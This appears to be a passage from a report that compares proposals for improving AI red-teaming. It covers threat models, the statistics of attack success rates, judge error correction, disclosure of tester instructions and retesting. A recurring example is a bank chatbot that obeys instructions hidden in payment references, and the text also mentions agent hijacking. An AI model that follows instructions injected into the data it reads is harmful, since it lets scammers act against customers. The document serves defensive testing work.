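Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. At the system level, it would cover seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The inception stage includes their questions about whether to build a system at all, and the design stage includes those about how its parts interact.

At the data stage, the red team asks who is missing from the training data and whether an attacker could have planted something in it. During development, it examines the outside code that the engineers rely on. At deployment, it checks whether the system can still do part of its job when an update fails. During maintenance, it checks whether anyone would notice the system slowly getting worse. Retirement also needs attention, because the bank will still have years of conversations about debts, illnesses and divorces after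 it switches off the chatbot, and somebody has to find and delete the copies in the backups.

Red teaming the model itself is closer to current practice. Testers look for the limits of the model's abilities, unusual cases that cause unexpected behaviour, and risks that haven't yet appeared in use. Majumdar and colleagues take their methods for this from Inie and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners and sorted their approaches into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

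They also want the two levels to inform each other. When the model testers find that the chatbot obeys an instruction in a payment reference, the system reviewers should recheck everything else it reads. When the reviewers learn that the bank will soon let the chatbot open disputes over larger sums, the model testers should change their priorities. Majumdar and colleagues also propose coordination centres that pass reports of flaws between companies, tagged with the model concerned. The bank could then hear about a weakness that another customer of its supplier had found.

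Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that security methods may not transfer well to systems whose outputs vary, that departments would have to cooperate in new ways, and that the proposal still needs new tools. Seven reviews would also be a lot for a small firm. The bank would probably gain most from the design review, because the payment-reference flaw began as a design decision.

### Rates that can be compared

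The recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues apply when an exercise produces attack success rates that somebody will compare. A red team that only needs to find an example of a failure does not have to follow them.

They recommend first defining what the rate is supposed to measure, using a "probabilistic threat model" that specifies what counts as success, the conditions under which the attacker works, and the distribution of goals, or how often attackers would pursue each one. The bank might assume that 60% of attempts aim to show a customer a fake login link, 30% to read somebody else's payments and 10% to open a false dispute. These figures would be guesses at first, though fraud records could improve them. If the bank published a rate for each goal, a reader who disagreed with its weights could recalculate the overall rate using different ones.

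Attack success rates must also be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack used the most promising of up to 392 replies to each request, while the older one used a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

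The test requests need checking too. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, and answering it isn't a failure.

Finally, testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

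Tα + F(1 − α).

Suppose 5% of attacks on the chatbot work, and the judge recognises 90% of those (T) but also counts 10% of the failed attacks as successes (F). The reported success rate will be about 14%. If the next version of the chatbot words its refusals more clearly, the judge might miscount only 2% of the failures, and the reported rate will drop to 6.4% although the chatbot is exactly as vulnerable as before. An analyst who knows both T and F can correct the reported rate by subtracting F from it and dividing the result by T − F. For the first version, that gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%.

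### Publishing the testers' instructions

From their 2026 experiment with an automated attacker, Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the organisers asked the testers to do. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differ in 13 ways, including their length, the time they allow, the examples they give and the expertise they assume. They want organisers to publish the instructions or, if the text could help attackers, describe them on those 13 points.

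Their attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples of harm and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. The area of risk named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical difference between areas changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and one between models by about 1.31.

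The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than the others because they come from five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. But disclosing the instructions is justified as long as they affect the result, whatever the reason. Disclosure is also the easiest of the reforms, since the organisers have already written the instructions.

### The CSET workshop

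CSET (2025) drew its recommendations from a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. Its most useful suggestion is that tests of a model's safeguards might always include a version of the model without them, for comparison, much as Nasr and colleagues did when they tested MELON.

CSET also suggests comparing successful prompts by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. This could help researchers sort a large collection of attacks, but it is a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word while keeping the same meaning.

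Other suggestions concern scope. CSET recommends that testers include the services connected to a model and repeat the exercise regularly. A developer could release a product to a small group first, so that the red team learns how people really use it. Developers could also define the few things a model may do and test whether anyone can make it do anything else. The bank's chatbot needs perhaps a dozen functions, so a list of them would be far shorter than a list of everything it must never do.

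CSET considers legal liability for harm, and narrow rules on subjects such as child protection, as ways to make companies take testing more seriously. It concedes that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open. It also wants a body such as NIST to publish a list of good testing practices.

CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer later interviewed 17 practitioners for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*. The practitioners agreed that a red-teaming report should contain the threat model, details of the method, the harms found and information that helps reduce them.

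### Attackers from OC3 to OC5

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to stop attackers from stealing a model or sabotaging the company that develops it. It proposes detailed specifications for red teams that match the strength of the expected attacker, measured on a scale of operational capacity (OC). OC3 refers to persistent non-state attackers, OC4 to leading institutions with strong hacking abilities, and OC5 to states with very large resources.

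For each level, a specification would set the size and skills of the team, the length of the test, the access the testers start with and the tactics they may use. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial red team can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. They would therefore give the testers an insider's passwords, entry to the building, full knowledge of the systems and network access like that a state could gain through an unknown software flaw. Finance testers may get similar help when they are stuck, but here it would be planned from the start.

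The specifications would also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, and require a retest. They would cover how to handle weaknesses that testers find but can't exploit. For example, CAISI couldn't exploit two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent until it combined them with agent hijacking.

The industry leaders, officials and other experts who set the paper's priorities ranked this proposal second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and the paper discloses that the proposal could expand Irregular's market. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

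A scammer with an ordinary bank account and a few hours to spend is far below OC3. The bank can adopt the practice of stating how strong an attacker it assumes, and leave the expensive tests to companies that have a valuable model to protect.

### Old practice and new ideas

The table compares the six proposals with three established or planned methods. A dash means the proposal adds little or nothing on that point. The ISO entries describe the planned scope of an unfinished document.

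| Proposal or method | Threat model | Scope | Tester independence | Disclosure | Statistics | Repair and retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank | Stated beforehand | Chosen and justified | Inside and outside members counted | Costs, and reasons for secrecy | Success criteria | Named person, check on repairs |
| Life-cycle red teaming | Covers interacting parts | Seven stages | Mixed team | Shared reports of flaws | – | Repairs tracked and checked |
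| Measurement rules | Includes frequency of goals | Any test that yields rates | – | Judge's error rates | Main subject | – |
| Published instructions | Shown by the brief | Shown by the brief | – | Main subject | Context for rates | – |
| CSET proposals | In every report | Connected services | Public testers can help | Shared good practice | Comparison without safeguards | Regular tests |
| OC3 to OC5 specifications | Set by attacker strength | The AI company's security | Approved expert teams | – | – | Deadlines and retests |
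| OWASP manual | Attacker and routes in | Models, applications, agents | No outside approval | Repeatable findings | Measurable outcomes | A separate phase |
| ISO project | Guidance planned | All types of AI system | Not settled | Guidance planned | Not settled | Not settled |
| Threat-led testing | Based on real attackers | Live critical functions | Authority supervises | Mainly to authorities | Goals reached or missed | Approved plan, new test within about three years |

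Much of the reformers' advice on threat models, scope and repair restates existing practice. Threat-led tests already use profiles of real attackers, and banks must put dates and names in their repair plans. AI guidance had also covered some of these points. OWASP (2025) announced an earlier red-teaming guide in January of that year and promised advice on problems ranging from weaknesses in the model to difficulties connecting it to other systems. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to set objectives, learn how the system works and identify threats before they attack anything.

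Restating good practice can still be useful, because Sinha and colleagues found no AI red-teaming papers that reported any preparation before the engagement. Gekker and colleagues also go further than the finance rules in one respect, because they want a timely retest as well as a repair plan.

The newest proposals concern statistics and disclosure. When a language model obeys, say, one hostile instruction in ten, testers need success rates and a way to correct the judge's mistakes. Finance rules have little need for these, because a bank's red team either reads another person's payment records or doesn't. Publishing the testers' instructions is also new, as is asking a red team to review a system's retirement.

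The new ideas could become part of the existing methods. OWASP invited public comments on its manual in the summer of 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a company that contributed to the manual. The statistics may end up in a companion ISO/IEC document, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, whose planned scope includes methods for analysing and interpreting the results of tests on text-based systems.

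### Where the reforms conflict

To compare two chatbots fairly, testers have to use the same goals, the same number of attempts and equally accurate judging. A tester who abandons the plan because she has noticed something odd about payment references makes the comparison unfair, but she may also discover something important. The bank can avoid this conflict by letting testers search freely first, then turning what they find into a fixed test and calculating rates only from that test.

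Definitions cause a related problem. Chouldechova and colleagues need a precise definition of harm to calculate a meaningful rate, but Feffer and colleagues found that fewer attacks succeeded when the instructions included one. The obvious compromise is to give the judge the full definition and the testers a looser brief.

If the bank publishes a brief that says "hide commands in payment references" before the repair is finished, scammers could use it as instructions. The bank could describe the brief in general terms at first, show the full text to its regulator and publish more once the repair has passed a retest. Feffer and colleagues similarly published their instruction templates but share the attacks and replies, some of which contain dangerous information, only with researchers and affected developers who request them.

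Deadlines are harder to apply to weaknesses that have no complete fix. The bank could require its engineers to contain a serious flaw within two weeks, for instance by removing the chatbot's access to payment references, and keep the wider class of weakness listed as open in its records, as Sinha and colleagues recommend.

### The bank's new test plan

Suppose the original exercise took two testers a month, or about 40 working days between them. The bank could combine the reforms as follows. The extra days are rough guesses for a modest chatbot, and another firm could need far more or far fewer.

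| Step | What the bank adds | Extra working days |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Four people spend half a day listing every text the chatbot reads and asking why it needs each one | 2 |
| Threat model | A page on the scammer, his likely goals and the distressed but honest customer, plus a result that would delay the launch | 2 |
| Instructions | An open brief for one tester and a brief with examples for the other, with both texts kept | 1 |
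| Comparison copy | A second chatbot without the safety filters | 3 |
| Judge check | Two people independently label the same 200 replies | 2 |
| Repeated attempts | Software runs each successful attack 50 times | 1 |
| Reports | A full report for engineers and the regulator, and a public one with costs and untested risks | 4 |
| Repair and retest | A named person for each serious flaw, and new attacks after every repair | 5 |

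The additions total 20 days and make the exercise 50% longer. If the bank had time for only five of those days, it should choose the design review, the threat model and the instructions. The design review would have revealed the payment reference, and a threat model that included honest customers would have given someone a reason to write as the widower.

If only 5% of attacks work, a random sample of 200 replies for checking the judge will contain about ten real successes, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The bank should add successful attacks that its testers have already confirmed, and use the random replies mainly to find out how often the judge counts a failed attack as a success. It also needs enough replies from each of the two copies of the chatbot, since the judge may make different mistakes on each.

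The plan also creates work after launch. Each time the supplier replaces the model, the bank would have to repeat the fixed test, recheck the judge and spend at least a few days searching for something new. This work might take five days. If the supplier changed the model four times a year, the repeats would take as much time as all the other additions together.

### Would the new plan find more?

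None of the six proposals comes with a trial showing that it finds more failures or reduces harm. The 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues comes closest, showing that changing the instructions can change how often attacks succeed. But a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that testers found more distinct flaws, and the experiment didn't test whether publishing instructions improves anything. Chouldechova and colleagues show that carelessly calculated attack success rates can mislead, which is a good reason to calculate them properly, but doing so doesn't fix a chatbot's flaws.

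Gekker and colleagues raise questions about security assessments that also apply to their own proposal. They want researchers to study whether assessments identify real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same results, whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents, and whether poorly designed assessments create a false sense of security.

A fair trial of the testing itself is feasible. Gray Swan's contests attracted hundreds of participants, so an organiser could assign volunteers at random to the old plan or the new one and give everyone a copy of the chatbot with the same planted flaws. Both groups should get the same total time, including preparation. Otherwise the new plan might do better only because it has 20 more days, which the bank could have spent on more attacks. Scorers shouldn't know which group a transcript came from, and should count sixty rewordings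 of one trick as one discovery.

If half of the testers would find a particular flaw under the old plan and 70% would under the new one, the organiser would need about 93 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The organiser can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the trial should also count flaws that nobody planted.

Tests with volunteers can't show whether a design review or a named repair manager makes customers safer, because those changes happen inside a company. A supplier with many business customers could introduce the new plan to them in random order over a year and compare those that have it with those still waiting. It should compare money lost to fraud or harm confirmed by an outsider rather than the number of reported incidents, because a bank that starts looking harder for problems will probably report more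 of them at first.
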